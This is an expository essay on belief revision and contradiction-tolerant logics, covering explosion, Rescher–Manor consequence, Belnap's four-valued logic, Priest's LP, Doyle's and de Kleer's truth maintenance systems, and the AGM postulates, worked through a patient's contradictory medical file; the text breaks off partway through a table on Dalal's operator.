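# Revising beliefs with and without global consistency: AGM and its contradiction-tolerant alternatives

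## How one contradiction can spoil a whole body of beliefs

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change their beliefs on learning something new. It became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), and grew out of work by programmers, who wanted sound procedures for updating databases, and philosophers, who wanted to know what makes a change of mind rational. Most updates are easy. If the new information fits with everything the reasoner already believes, the reasoner just adds it.

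New information can contradict what someone already believes. *Inconsistency Handling*, a lecture by Straß and Karge from TU Dresden, gives the example of someone who believes that all European swans are white, that a bird caught in a trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. These beliefs imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. The four beliefs and the observation cannot all be true, but any four of the five can be, so logic alone does not determine which one to give up.

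Since 1985 the dominant model of belief revision has been AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which requires the reasoner to end up with beliefs that are consistent as a whole. An older tradition lets a contradiction stand and restricts what the reasoner may infer from it. Without that restriction, even a small contradiction of the kind people live with all the time would imply every statement, as it does in classical logic.

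### Belief sets and belief bases

Formal work on the subject represents beliefs as sentences. Letters stand for simple statements, and four signs combine them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and → for "if … then". A sentence follows from a set of sentences if it is true under every assignment of true or false to the letters that makes the whole set true. Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of the set A. It contains A itself, and taking consequences a second time adds nothing new. It also never loses a sentence when A grows, a property called monotony. Under classical logic, therefore, someone with contradictory beliefs can't remove the contradiction by learning more, only by giving something up.

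A belief set is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. If it contains "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*", it also contains "Either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" and infinitely many other sentences that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this idealization by interpreting a belief set as what a person is committed to, whether or not the person has worked it out.

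A belief base is a set of explicitly held sentences, usually finite, that need not contain its own consequences. Databases and medical files are bases. Two people can hold different bases that have the same consequences, and may then revise their beliefs differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets, which include all the consequences of their bases, are identical. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it.

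A reasoner can change a body of beliefs in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and enough others that the remaining beliefs don't imply it. For example, someone who believes p and p→q must give up at least one of them to stop believing q. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever the theory requires.

### A patient's record

A doctor opens the file of a new patient. It has four entries, which came from different clinics:

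1. Allergic to penicillin and asthmatic (a∧c).
2. Not allergic to penicillin but asthmatic (¬a∧c).
3. Over 65 (d).
4. If over 65, due for a flu vaccine (d→e).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that computers often hold inconsistent information because of data-entry mistakes or because the data came from several sources. No cleaning technique is guaranteed to remove every inconsistency.

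Entries 1 and 2 contradict each other only about penicillin. But in classical logic, a sentence and its negation together imply every sentence. Logicians call this explosion, and the proof takes three steps.

1. From p, infer p∨q. An "or" sentence is true as soon as one half is true, so q can be anything at all.
2. Bring in ¬p, which the reasoner also believes.
3. Since ¬p rules out the left half of p∨q, the right half must be true. So q.

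William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, though it is usually named after C. I. Lewis, who published it in the twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became orthodox only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century. The Cologne School of the late fifteenth century rejected step 3, which logicians call disjunctive syllogism. One might reject this step because ¬p rules out p only if the two can't both hold, and the reasoner in the proof has just accepted both.

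Rejecting a step is not enough to stop explosion, though, because q also follows directly from the definition of consequence given above. No assignment of true and false makes p and ¬p true together, so none makes them both true and q false. Stopping explosion therefore requires changing that definition or keeping p and ¬p from serving as premises in the same argument.

The proof applies to the file with q standing for "not due for a flu vaccine" (¬e). Entry 1 gives a, and therefore a∨¬e. Entry 2 gives ¬a, so ¬e follows and the patient is not due for a vaccine. But entries 3 and 4 give e, so the patient is also due for one. The same steps prove that the patient has diabetes, that the patient does not have diabetes, and that the patient is nine years old. The file is trivial, which in this field means that it implies every sentence of the language. Any doctor reading it would call someone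 about the penicillin and still book the vaccine.

A reasoner who closes an inconsistent base under classical consequence and then discards the base can also no longer tell which sentences conflicted. Suppose a second file has no dispute about allergies but lists two conflicting blood groups. The two files are different bases, and a clerk could see what needs attention in each. But they have the same set of consequences, because the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language.

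### What the two versions of the file agree on

One way to get sense out of the file is to look at its consistent parts. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent part of a base to which no further member of the base can be added without contradiction. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor built a theory of inference on this idea in 1970. The patient's file has exactly two such subsets:

- {a∧c, d, d→e}, which implies a, c, d and e;
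- {¬a∧c, d, d→e}, which implies ¬a, c, d and e.

Entries 3 and 4 alone are also consistent, but they are not maximal, because entry 1 or entry 2 can be added without creating a contradiction.

The conclusion that the patient is due for a flu vaccine (e) still looks about as well supported as it could be. It rests on entries 3 and 4, which play no part in the conflict, and it follows whichever version of the allergy is right. The conclusion that the patient is asthmatic (c) is less secure. Both versions of the file imply it, so a doctor who accepts whatever the two have in common will accept it. But each entry that mentions asthma is also half of the contradiction, and one of those two entries is certainly wrong about something. A doctor who sets both aside as unreliable will still conclude that the vaccine is due, but not that the patient is asthmatic. Both approaches are defensible. The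 agreement about asthma is good evidence if two clinics examined the patient independently, but much weaker evidence if one clinic copied the other's notes and garbled them, and the four formulas don't show which happened.

### Repair the beliefs, or restrict the inferences

The reasoner can restore consistency by deleting entry 1, entry 2, or both from the file, or by rewriting them to remove only the disputed part. Classical logic is then safe to use again. But somebody has to choose what to remove, possibly with no good grounds for choosing, and a wrong choice about penicillin could be dangerous.

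The reasoner can instead keep all four entries and restrict inference, so that the rest of the file is usable before the allergy question is settled. Straß and Karge distinguish two ways to do this. One keeps classical logic but applies it only within maximal consistent subsets of the base. The other applies a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement, to the whole base.

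Restricting inference can also block conclusions we want to keep. In classical logic, entry 4 of the file, "if over 65, due for a vaccine", is equivalent to "not over 65, or due for a vaccine" (¬d∨e). Inferring e from that and d uses the same move as step 3 of the explosion proof, which rules out one half of an "or" and keeps the other. So a logic that reads entry 4 this way and avoids explosion by rejecting step 3 outright also blocks the conclusion that the patient is due for a vaccine, even though no one disputes the patient's age. Much of the technical work on contradiction-tolerant reasoning tries to prevent the harmful uses of this step while keeping the useful ones.

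### Three measures

A method's inferential power depends on which conclusions it still lets us draw. For the patient's file, we test this with c and e. Drawing more conclusions is not always better, since classical logic lets us derive c and e but also ¬c and ¬e.

Stability is the degree to which beliefs unrelated to an input survive the update. Suppose the file had only entries 1, 3 and 4, with no contradiction, and then an allergy test came back negative. The test has no bearing on the patient's asthma or age, so one would expect those beliefs to stay, but consistency doesn't guarantee that they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that AGM doesn't recommend but that meets all of its postulates for revision. Whenever the input contradicts the old beliefs, this operation discards them all and keeps only the input and its consequences. The doctor would then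 know only that the patient isn't allergic to penicillin.

The remaining measure is the amount of computation required. Complexity theory classifies problems by how hard they are to solve. One standard example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*). Checking whether a base is consistent is the same problem. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) define P as the set of problems solvable in polynomial time, and NP as the set of problems whose solutions are verifiable in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

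Testing consistency is in NP because checking a proposed assignment against each entry is quick. Finding an assignment that works can be much harder, since four letters allow only 16 assignments but 300 letters allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The class coNP contains problems where a "no" answer is quick to verify. Whether e follows from a set of entries is a coNP question, because a single assignment that makes the entries true and e false shows that e doesn't follow. A "yes" answer means that no such assignment exists.

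Reasoning with maximal consistent subsets combines two kinds of search. Take the question "Is there a consistent part of the base that implies e?" Even given the right part, checking that it implies e is a coNP problem. Questions of this form, "there is something such that for every assignment …", make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Its counterpart with the quantifiers swapped, Π₂ᵖ, includes the question whether every maximal consistent subset implies e. The two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, just above NP and coNP. The number of maximal consistent subsets helps illustrate the difficulty. One dispute like the one about penicillin produces two of them, and thirty separate disputes produce more than a billion.

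Nobody has proved that any of these classes is harder than P. In November 2026 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of the consistency problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of letters. We can therefore no longer safely say that testing consistency must take exponential time.

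The discovery has changed little so far for someone with an actual database. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. The discovery also doesn't move any problem from one complexity class to another. A proof that P equals NP would collapse every class described here into P, and we would then need much finer distinctions to compare how much computation each method takes.

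## Early systems for reasoning from contradictory data, 1970 to 1986

Logicians and programmers were reasoning from contradictory data well before AGM appeared in 1985. Logicians wanted to determine what follows from an inconsistent set of sentences, while programmers needed a way to continue a search when their programs ran into contradictions, as they often did.

### Inference from the consistent parts

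Rescher and Manor's *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (1970) defines two kinds of consequence using the maximal consistent subsets of a base. The patient's file has two such subsets, one with entry 1 (a∧c) and one with entry 2 (¬a∧c). A sentence is an inevitable consequence of the base if it follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a weak consequence if it follows from at least one. The more common names today are skeptical and credulous consequence.

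Both subsets imply that the patient is asthmatic (c), over 65 (d) and due for a flu vaccine (e), so all three are skeptical consequences. One subset implies the penicillin claim a and the other implies ¬a, so neither is a skeptical consequence. The skeptical consequences of the file are exactly Cn({c, d, e}). This set is consistent, so classical logic is safe to use on it.

Credulous consequence adds a, which follows from one subset, and ¬a, which follows from the other. It never adds a∧¬a, because no consistent subset implies a contradiction. Two credulous conclusions therefore can't always be joined with "and", which prevents explosion. The proof that the patient is not due for a vaccine needed a∨¬e from entry 1 and ¬a from entry 2. Each is a credulous consequence, but no consistent subset contains both entries, so ¬e doesn't follow.

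Rescher and Manor also show that the credulous consequences of a base determine its maximal consistent subsets, up to logical equivalence. The file with the penicillin dispute and the file with two blood groups therefore have different credulous consequences, although their classical consequences are the same.

Rescher and Manor thought credulous consequence too broad and skeptical consequence too narrow to count as the content of a base. They proposed ranking the subsets by preference and accepting whatever follows from all the preferred ones. If the second clinic ran an allergy test and the first only copied an old note, a doctor could prefer the subset with entry 2 and conclude ¬a. Most of the 1970 paper discusses where such preferences might come from. The idea came back at the end of the 1980s. Roos (2024) notes in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* that Gerhard Brewka's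 "preferred subtheories" and Roos's own logic both draw conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets.

The method's weak point is that its answers depend on how someone has divided the information into entries. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens 2003) gives an abstract example that also applies to the patient's file. If the second clinic had written its allergy note and the vaccination rule as one entry, ¬a∧c∧(d→e), anyone who kept entry 1 would have to drop the rule as well. Then e would no longer follow from every subset, and the skeptical doctor would stop booking the vaccine, even though no fact about the patient or vaccines had changed.

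Batens concludes that these consequence relations suit cases in which each premise has a different source, such as a meeting where each premise is everything that one participant said. A maximal consistent subset then represents a largest possible group of people who don't contradict one another. Losing e makes some sense on this reading, because the vaccination rule comes from a source whom another source contradicts. It is still severe, because someone who disputes one half of a colleague's statement usually doesn't dispute the other half. Batens therefore strengthens the relations so that the undisputed half can be kept.

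The comparison with a meeting goes back to the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who published the first formal paraconsistent logic in 1948. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each participant in a discussion has consistent opinions, and a sentence holds if it is true according to at least one participant. So a and ¬a can both hold without a∧¬a holding. But Jaśkowski's logic doesn't let us combine statements by different participants, even when they are compatible. If one participant says d and another says ¬d∨e, e doesn't follow, since the second may believe ¬d∨e only because they think the patient is under 65. Jaśkowski added a special conditional to get around this. Rescher and Manor don't need one, because they allow any classical inference whose premises all belong to one consistent subset.

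### Belnap's four values

Another approach is to change the logic and apply it to all the premises instead of choosing among them. Belnap's *How a Computer Should Think* (2019), a reprint of a 1977 essay, concerns a computer that answers questions using information from several people who are mostly reliable but sometimes contradict each other. The computer should not start giving irrelevant answers when this happens.

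Belnap's computer stores one of four values for each atomic sentence. *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics* gives the standard reading of them:

- T: told only that it is true;
- F: told only that it is false;
- B: told both;
- N: told neither.

The values record what people have told the computer, which may differ from the facts. In the patient's file, a has the value B and c has the value T. Diabetes has the value N because nobody has mentioned it.

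Belnap evaluates the evidence for a compound sentence's truth separately from the evidence for its falsity. "p and q" counts as told true if both p and q do, and as told false if at least one of them does. "p or q" counts as told true if at least one of them does, and as told false if both do. Negation swaps told true and told false, so it turns T into F and F into T, and leaves B and N unchanged. These rules produce the following tables.

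| p∧q | q = T | q = B | q = N | q = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p = T** | T | B | N | F |
| **p = B** | B | B | F | F |
| **p = N** | N | F | N | F |
| **p = F** | F | F | F | F |

| p∨q | q = T | q = B | q = N | q = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p = T** | T | T | T | T |
| **p = B** | T | B | T | B |
| **p = N** | T | T | N | N |
| **p = F** | T | B | N | F |

The value of B∧N is F, which looks strange at first. The computer has evidence against the conjunct valued B, and that is enough to count against the whole conjunction. It has no evidence for the conjunct valued N, so it can't count the conjunction as told true.

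Logicians call T and B the designated values. A conclusion follows from some premises if every assignment of the four values that gives all the premises a designated value also gives the conclusion one. Explosion fails because an assignment can give p the value B and q the value F, in which case p and ¬p are both designated but q is not.

Four values are enough for a computer that gets its information from people, but may not be enough for one that gets it from other such computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* gives the example of a server that receives T ("told only true") for a sentence from one computer and B ("told both true and false") for the same sentence from another. None of the four values expresses this combination. Allowing every combination of the four gives sixteen values.

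### Priest's Logic of Paradox

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, dates from 1979 and uses only the values T, F and B. Its truth tables are Belnap's with the N row and column deleted. The Argentinian logician Florencio Asenjo had suggested the three values in 1966.

Priest had a different purpose from Belnap's. He thought that some contradictions are true, for example that the sentence "This sentence is not true" is both true and not true. A hospital can use LP without agreeing with him. Tanaka, Berto and colleagues (2013) point out in *Paraconsistency* that one can use a paraconsistent logic to reason from inconsistent information while thinking that no contradiction is true.

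LP defines consequence as Belnap's logic does. A conclusion follows in LP if no assignment of T, F and B makes every premise T or B and the conclusion F. Without N, every sentence is true, false or both, so p∨¬p is always T or B. LP has the same logical truths as classical logic and differs from it only in what follows from premises.

In any assignment where all four entries of the patient's file are T or B, entry 1 makes a and c designated and entry 2 makes ¬a designated, since a conjunction is designated only if both halves are. Both a and ¬a are designated only when a is B. Entry 3 makes d designated. So a, ¬a, c and d all follow from the file in LP, and so does a∧¬a, which was not even a credulous consequence. Neither diabetes nor its negation follows.

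The vaccine doesn't follow either. Entry 4, in the form ¬d∨e, is designated under this assignment:

- a = B and c = T;
- d = B, so ¬d = B as well;
- e = F, so ¬d∨e = B.

All four entries are T or B, and e is F. The assignment treats the patient's age as contradictory although the file contains no dispute about it, and LP allows this. Deleting entries 1 and 2 would not help, because the same values for d and e show that e does not follow even from d and ¬d∨e alone. LP contains the damage from a contradiction very well, but it also blocks ordinary inferences in files without contradictions, which is a serious defect.

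Adding a better "if" solves part of the problem. *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) describes an extension of LP with a conditional p⊃q that is T when p is F and otherwise has the value of q. If d and d⊃e are both designated, e must be too, so e follows from a file that states entry 4 with this conditional. But we still can't conclude ¬d from d⊃e and ¬e, because e might be B while d is T. A doctor who rules out drug X also still can't infer drug Y from the entry "the patient takes drug X or drug Y".

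### Assuming no more contradiction than necessary

In 1991 Priest proposed a remedy, minimally inconsistent LP, that leaves the truth tables unchanged. It ignores assignments like the one that blocked e, which gave B to d although the premises did not require it. It keeps only the assignments that make every premise designated and give B to a minimal set of atoms, meaning that no other assignment that makes every premise designated gives B to a proper subset of them. A conclusion follows if it is designated under every remaining assignment.

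In the patient's file, only a must be B, so the remaining assignments give B to a alone. Since c and d are designated and not B, they are T. Then ¬d is F, so ¬d∨e can be designated only if e is. Since e is not B either, it must be T. That leaves a single assignment, in which the vaccine is due again.

| Method | a | ¬a | a∧¬a | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical consequence | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
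| Credulous consequence | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Belnap's logic and LP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the premises are consistent, the smallest possible set of contradictory atoms is empty, and minimally inconsistent LP gives exactly the classical consequences. But new information can cancel old conclusions. Suppose a fifth entry says that the patient is not over 65. Then d must be B as well, so ¬d∨e is designated whatever value e has, and e no longer follows. That seems right, because the case for the vaccine depended on the patient's age.

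Minimally inconsistent LP is less sensitive than Rescher and Manor's method to how the clinics worded their entries. Joining entries 2 and 4 with "and" makes no difference, because a conjunction is designated exactly when both halves are. The methods differ because Rescher and Manor accept or reject whole entries, while Priest locates the contradiction in atomic sentences. Priest's method is better if a clinic just made a mistake about penicillin. If the clinic mixed up two patients, its whole entry is suspect, and Priest's method relies too much on the parts that aren't contradicted.

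The adaptive logics that Diderik Batens and colleagues developed in Belgium also treat premises as consistently as possible. In an adaptive logic, one may infer e from d and ¬d∨e on the condition that d is not contradictory. If a later step of the proof shows that d is contradictory, the reasoner withdraws e and anything inferred from it. Batens proved in *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms* that one can obtain all the unranked Rescher–Manor relations from adaptive logics by interpreting the premises suitably.

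### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Programmers also needed to withdraw conclusions, so they had the computer record its reasons for them. McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990) traces the truth maintenance system (TMS) to Jon Doyle's 1978 MIT master's thesis. Doyle published the work the next year. The TMS was a separate module that could serve many programs. The main program, called the problem solver, drew the inferences and reported each one to the TMS, which kept track of what to believe.

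De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) shows why such records are useful. A program must choose 0 or 1 for each of three variables x, y and z, and every choice triggers a slow calculation. The results for x and y must differ, and so must the results for y and z. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Chronological backtracking, in which the program undoes its most recent choice whenever it reaches a contradiction, takes 14. Some of these are unnecessary, because if x = 0 and y = 0 conflict, trying another value for z can't help. Chronological backtracking also discards results that the program will need again. A program that has recorded what each result depends on can go straight back to a choice that caused the contradiction, and it needs only six calculations, one for each value of each variable.

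In Doyle's system, every sentence has a node, which is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A sentence and its negation can both be out, so being out is not the same as being believed false. A node is in if it has a valid justification, which consists of a list of nodes that must be in and a list of nodes that must be out. The second list makes assumptions possible, since the system can believe something for as long as it has no reason to believe something else. The system also rejects circular support, so two beliefs can't be justified only by each other.

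For the patient's file, we can have the system believe each of entries 1 and 2 as long as "this entry is wrong" is out, and accept entries 3 and 4 outright.

1. Nothing supports "entry 1 is wrong" or "entry 2 is wrong", so both entries are in. So are a, ¬a, c, d and e, each with its justification.
2. The problem solver reports that a and ¬a together are a contradiction. The node for the contradiction comes in.
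3. The system follows the justifications back from the contradiction and finds two assumptions behind it, entry 1 and entry 2. It records this pair as a nogood, a set of assumptions known to conflict, so that it never has to discover the conflict again.
4. It picks one of them as the culprit, say entry 1, and adds a justification for "entry 1 is wrong" that cites entry 2.
5. "Entry 1 is wrong" comes in, so entry 1 and a go out, and the contradiction goes out with them. The asthma (c) stays in because entry 2 supports it too. The patient's age and the vaccine stay in because their justifications never mentioned either entry.

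Steps 3 and 4 are dependency-directed backtracking, which Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman introduced in 1977. The system ends up believing ¬a, c, d and e, and it always works with a single consistent state. Unlike a clerk who deletes entry 1, it can undo the repair. If the second clinic reports that its entry was a mistake, entry 2 goes out, which removes the case against entry 1, and a comes back in.

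The recorded justifications protect unrelated beliefs well, but they don't identify which entry is wrong. If the system had rejected entry 2, it would have concluded that the patient is allergic. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes the systems of this period as practical procedures that lacked a systematic theory of rational belief change. That lack matters most when a system has to choose which entry to reject.

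### De Kleer's several contexts

Johan de Kleer, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought that Doyle's system went too far in avoiding contradictions. If two assumptions A and B conflict, the system works with one and sets the other aside. But the conflict only means that no conclusion should depend on both A and B, and it may still be important to find out what follows from each separately. Comparing two solutions is hard when the system can hold only one at a time. Switching between them is also awkward, because the only direct way is to introduce a new contradiction, which then stays in the records permanently.

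De Kleer had met this problem in a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits. The program assumes that every component works and predicts the meter readings. In a faulty circuit the predictions eventually contradict each other, and these contradictions help locate the fault, so the program has to retain them. De Kleer pointed out that few problem solvers would actually deduce everything from a contradiction, as explosion permits. The main difficulty was the amount of work needed to determine which beliefs a contradiction affects. Earlier systems avoided that work by requiring consistency.

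His assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, labels every sentence in advance with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. De Kleer calls these sets environments. The label leaves out any environment that contains a nogood. It also leaves out any environment that contains a smaller one already in the label, because whatever follows from a set of assumptions also follows from any larger set that includes it. For the patient's file, let the numbers 1 to 4 stand for the assumptions that the corresponding entries are right.

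| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| a | {1} |
| ¬a | {2} |
| c | {1}, {2} |
| d | {3} |
| e | {3, 4} |

When the problem solver reports a new inference, the ATMS computes the conclusion's label. It merges one environment from each premise's label, in every possible combination, and discards any result that contains a nogood or another result. The vaccine conclusion e comes from d, with label {3}, and the rule d→e, with label {4}, so its label is {3, 4}.

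The contradiction derived from a and ¬a has the environment {1, 2}, which the system records as a nogood. The system doesn't have to choose which assumption to reject, and all four entries remain available. If the problem solver then tries the explosion proof, it infers a∨¬e, labelled {1}, and combines this with ¬a, labelled {2}, to infer ¬e. The merged environment, {1, 2}, is a nogood, so ¬e gets an empty label and the system doesn't believe it under any assumptions.

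A context consists of the assumptions in a consistent environment together with everything that the recorded inferences derive from them. The ATMS can determine whether e holds in the context of {1, 3, 4} just by checking whether {3, 4} is a subset of {1, 3, 4}. The two largest consistent environments here are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, which correspond exactly to Rescher and Manor's maximal consistent subsets. A sentence with a non-empty label is a credulous consequence of the file, and a sentence that holds in both of the largest contexts is a skeptical one. The correspondence is limited because the ATMS uses only the inferences that the problem solver has reported and may miss others that classical logic allows.

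Doyle's system keeps one consistent state, while de Kleer's ATMS can hold incompatible contexts at the same time, for as long as they are needed. Each context is consistent, but the database as a whole doesn't have to be.

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, yet de Kleer considered the system practical for a thousand assumptions. Most environments contain some small nogood, so the ATMS never needs to build them. It can record thirty separate disputes like the one about penicillin as thirty nogoods with two assumptions each, without listing all the maximal consistent subsets. The system becomes impractical when a single conclusion depends on all thirty disputes. If a diagnosis requires thirty findings, and either side of a different dispute supports each finding, its label has to list more than a billion environments.

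Almeida and Casals report that most belief revision programs of this era ran only on toy examples, but they count a circuit-diagnosis system built on the ATMS among the few that reached real use. De Kleer did not recommend the ATMS for every problem. It looks for all solutions, and making it stop at fewer takes extra work, so Doyle's kind of system is often the better choice for a program that needs only one.

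## The AGM model and its demand for consistency, 1985 to 1997

A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction back to the two entries that caused it, but it has no principled way to decide which one to reject. The AGM model partly fills this gap by setting conditions that any rational change of belief must meet, including that the resulting beliefs are consistent. These conditions don't determine which clinic a doctor should trust.

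The AGM model joined two lines of work. Alchourrón, in Buenos Aires, and Makinson, in Beirut, had studied how legal codes change, while Gärdenfors, in Lund, had drawn up general conditions for changing beliefs. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave a method for removing a belief and proved that it yields exactly the operations that meet Gärdenfors's conditions. Delgrande (2025) still calls AGM the central approach to belief change.

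### The eight postulates

Let K be a belief set and p the new information, or input. K+p denotes expansion, which gives Cn(K∪{p}), and K∗p denotes revision. In AGM, revision must satisfy six basic postulates and two supplementary ones, the last two in the table.

| Postulate | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The reasoner believes the input afterwards. |
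| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The reasoner adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the input imply together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the input doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the reasoner adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | Only a self-contradictory input can produce contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
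| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Learning p and q together gives nothing beyond what one gets by learning p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q fits with the beliefs held after learning p, learning both together gives all of that too. |

The supplementary postulates constrain how a reasoner's revisions by different inputs relate to each other. Hans Rott showed that, given the six basic postulates, they are equivalent to a single condition on inputs of the form "p or q". Suppose a doctor learns that a rash comes from an allergy or an infection. The doctor's new beliefs must be the ones they would have held after learning it was an allergy, the ones they would have held after learning it was an infection, or the beliefs common to both sets.

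Success is the most disputed of the basic postulates. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land at the same time. One such experiment might not be enough to change the scientist's mind. Gärdenfors can reply that revision begins only once someone has accepted the input, but then the theory doesn't address the difficult question of when to accept it.

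Consistency, by contrast, has no condition attached about K. However bad the reasoner's beliefs were beforehand, a consistent input has to leave them consistent.

### Choosing what to give up

Suppose a doctor believes that a patient takes drug X (p) and drug Y (q), so K = Cn({p, q}). A pharmacist then reports that the patient doesn't take both, which is ¬(p∧q). The doctor must stop believing p∧q before adding the report.

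AGM handles the removal with remainders. A remainder is a largest possible part of K that doesn't imply the unwanted sentence. Here there are three:

- Cn({p}), which keeps drug X;
- Cn({q}), which keeps drug Y;
- Cn({p↔q}), which keeps only the belief that the patient takes both drugs or neither.

The last one looks odd, because nobody wrote "both or neither" in the file. But K contains all its own consequences, and AGM gives them the same standing as the beliefs they came from. (Methods that work on belief bases can avoid this.)

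A selection function then picks the best remainders, and the doctor keeps whatever the selected ones have in common. This is partial meet contraction, written K÷p for the removal of p. Revision follows from it by the Levi identity, which Levi and Gärdenfors proposed:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p.

Revision first removes the negation of the input from K, then adds the input. The order matters because if the doctor added a conflicting report first, K would become the whole language, whatever K and the report had been, leaving nothing to guide the removal.

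| Remainders selected | What survives the removal | Beliefs after adding the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cn({p}) | X | X but not Y |
| Cn({q}) | Y | Y but not X |
| Cn({p}) and Cn({q}) | X or Y | exactly one of the two |
| all three | only logical truths | not both |

Every row satisfies the six basic postulates. By the representation theorem for revision, an operation meets all six if and only if some selection function produces it in this way. If the selection function also follows a transitive preference among remainders, the operation meets the two supplementary postulates as well, and every operation that meets all eight comes from such a function. So anyone who accepts the postulates has no further grounds for rejecting the construction, but the postulates don't determine which row the doctor should choose.

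Gärdenfors proposed basing the choice on epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and how reluctant one should be to give them up. Laws of nature, for example, should usually outrank single facts because they explain more. Unless p is a logical truth, which cannot be removed, a belief q in K survives the removal of p if p∨q is more entrenched than p. If the doctor is surer of drug X than of drug Y, removing p∧q keeps the belief about X and drops the one about Y. Contraction by entrenchment coincides with partial meet contraction based on a transitive preference.

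The most debated postulate for contraction is Recovery, which requires that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though only the novel supports this. The problem is less pressing for revision because, under the Levi identity, revision removes a sentence and then adds its negation.

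### Spheres and ranked worlds

The same theory can also be pictured with possible worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence letter. A belief set corresponds to the worlds where all its sentences are true, so the more someone believes, the fewer worlds remain.

In 1988 Adam Grove pictured these worlds as the innermost sphere in a nested series. Larger spheres also include worlds further from what the reasoner believes. To revise by p, the reasoner finds the smallest sphere that contains any world where p is true. The new beliefs are whatever holds in all the p-worlds of that sphere. Grove proved that revision by spheres is equivalent to revision that meets all eight postulates.

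Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a version in 1991 for languages with finitely many letters. Each belief set K has a ranking of all the worlds, with ties allowed, in which the lowest-ranked (most plausible) worlds are exactly those where K is true. K∗p consists of what is true in all the lowest-ranked p-worlds. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) states the theorem that an operation on consistent belief sets satisfies the postulates if and only if such rankings exist. Sauerwald (2021) extended the approach to revising bases in every logic with a classical model-theoretic semantics.

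Ranked worlds also explain the extreme selection functions. Each remainder corresponds to one world where the input is true. If a doctor always selects a single remainder, any report that contradicts K leaves her with a single world, and so with a definite opinion on every question the language can express. If she always selects all the remainders, such a report lets in every world where it is true, and she keeps only the report and its consequences. This is the destructive operation from the first section, which discards her beliefs about the patient's asthma and age because of an allergy test.

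### Dalal's operator

The postulates leave the ranking of worlds open, so it has to be supplied separately. In 1988, Mukesh Dalal proposed ranking worlds by distance. *Preliminary Considerations on the Modelling of Belief Change* explains that the distance between two worlds, in his proposal, is the number of atomic sentences on which they disagree. A world's rank is its distance from the nearest world where K is true. In the example of the two drugs, K is true only in the world where the patient takes both.

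| World | Distance from K | Is the report ¬(p∧q) true? |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | no |
| X only | 1 | yes |
| Y only | 1 | yes |
| neither | 2 | yes |

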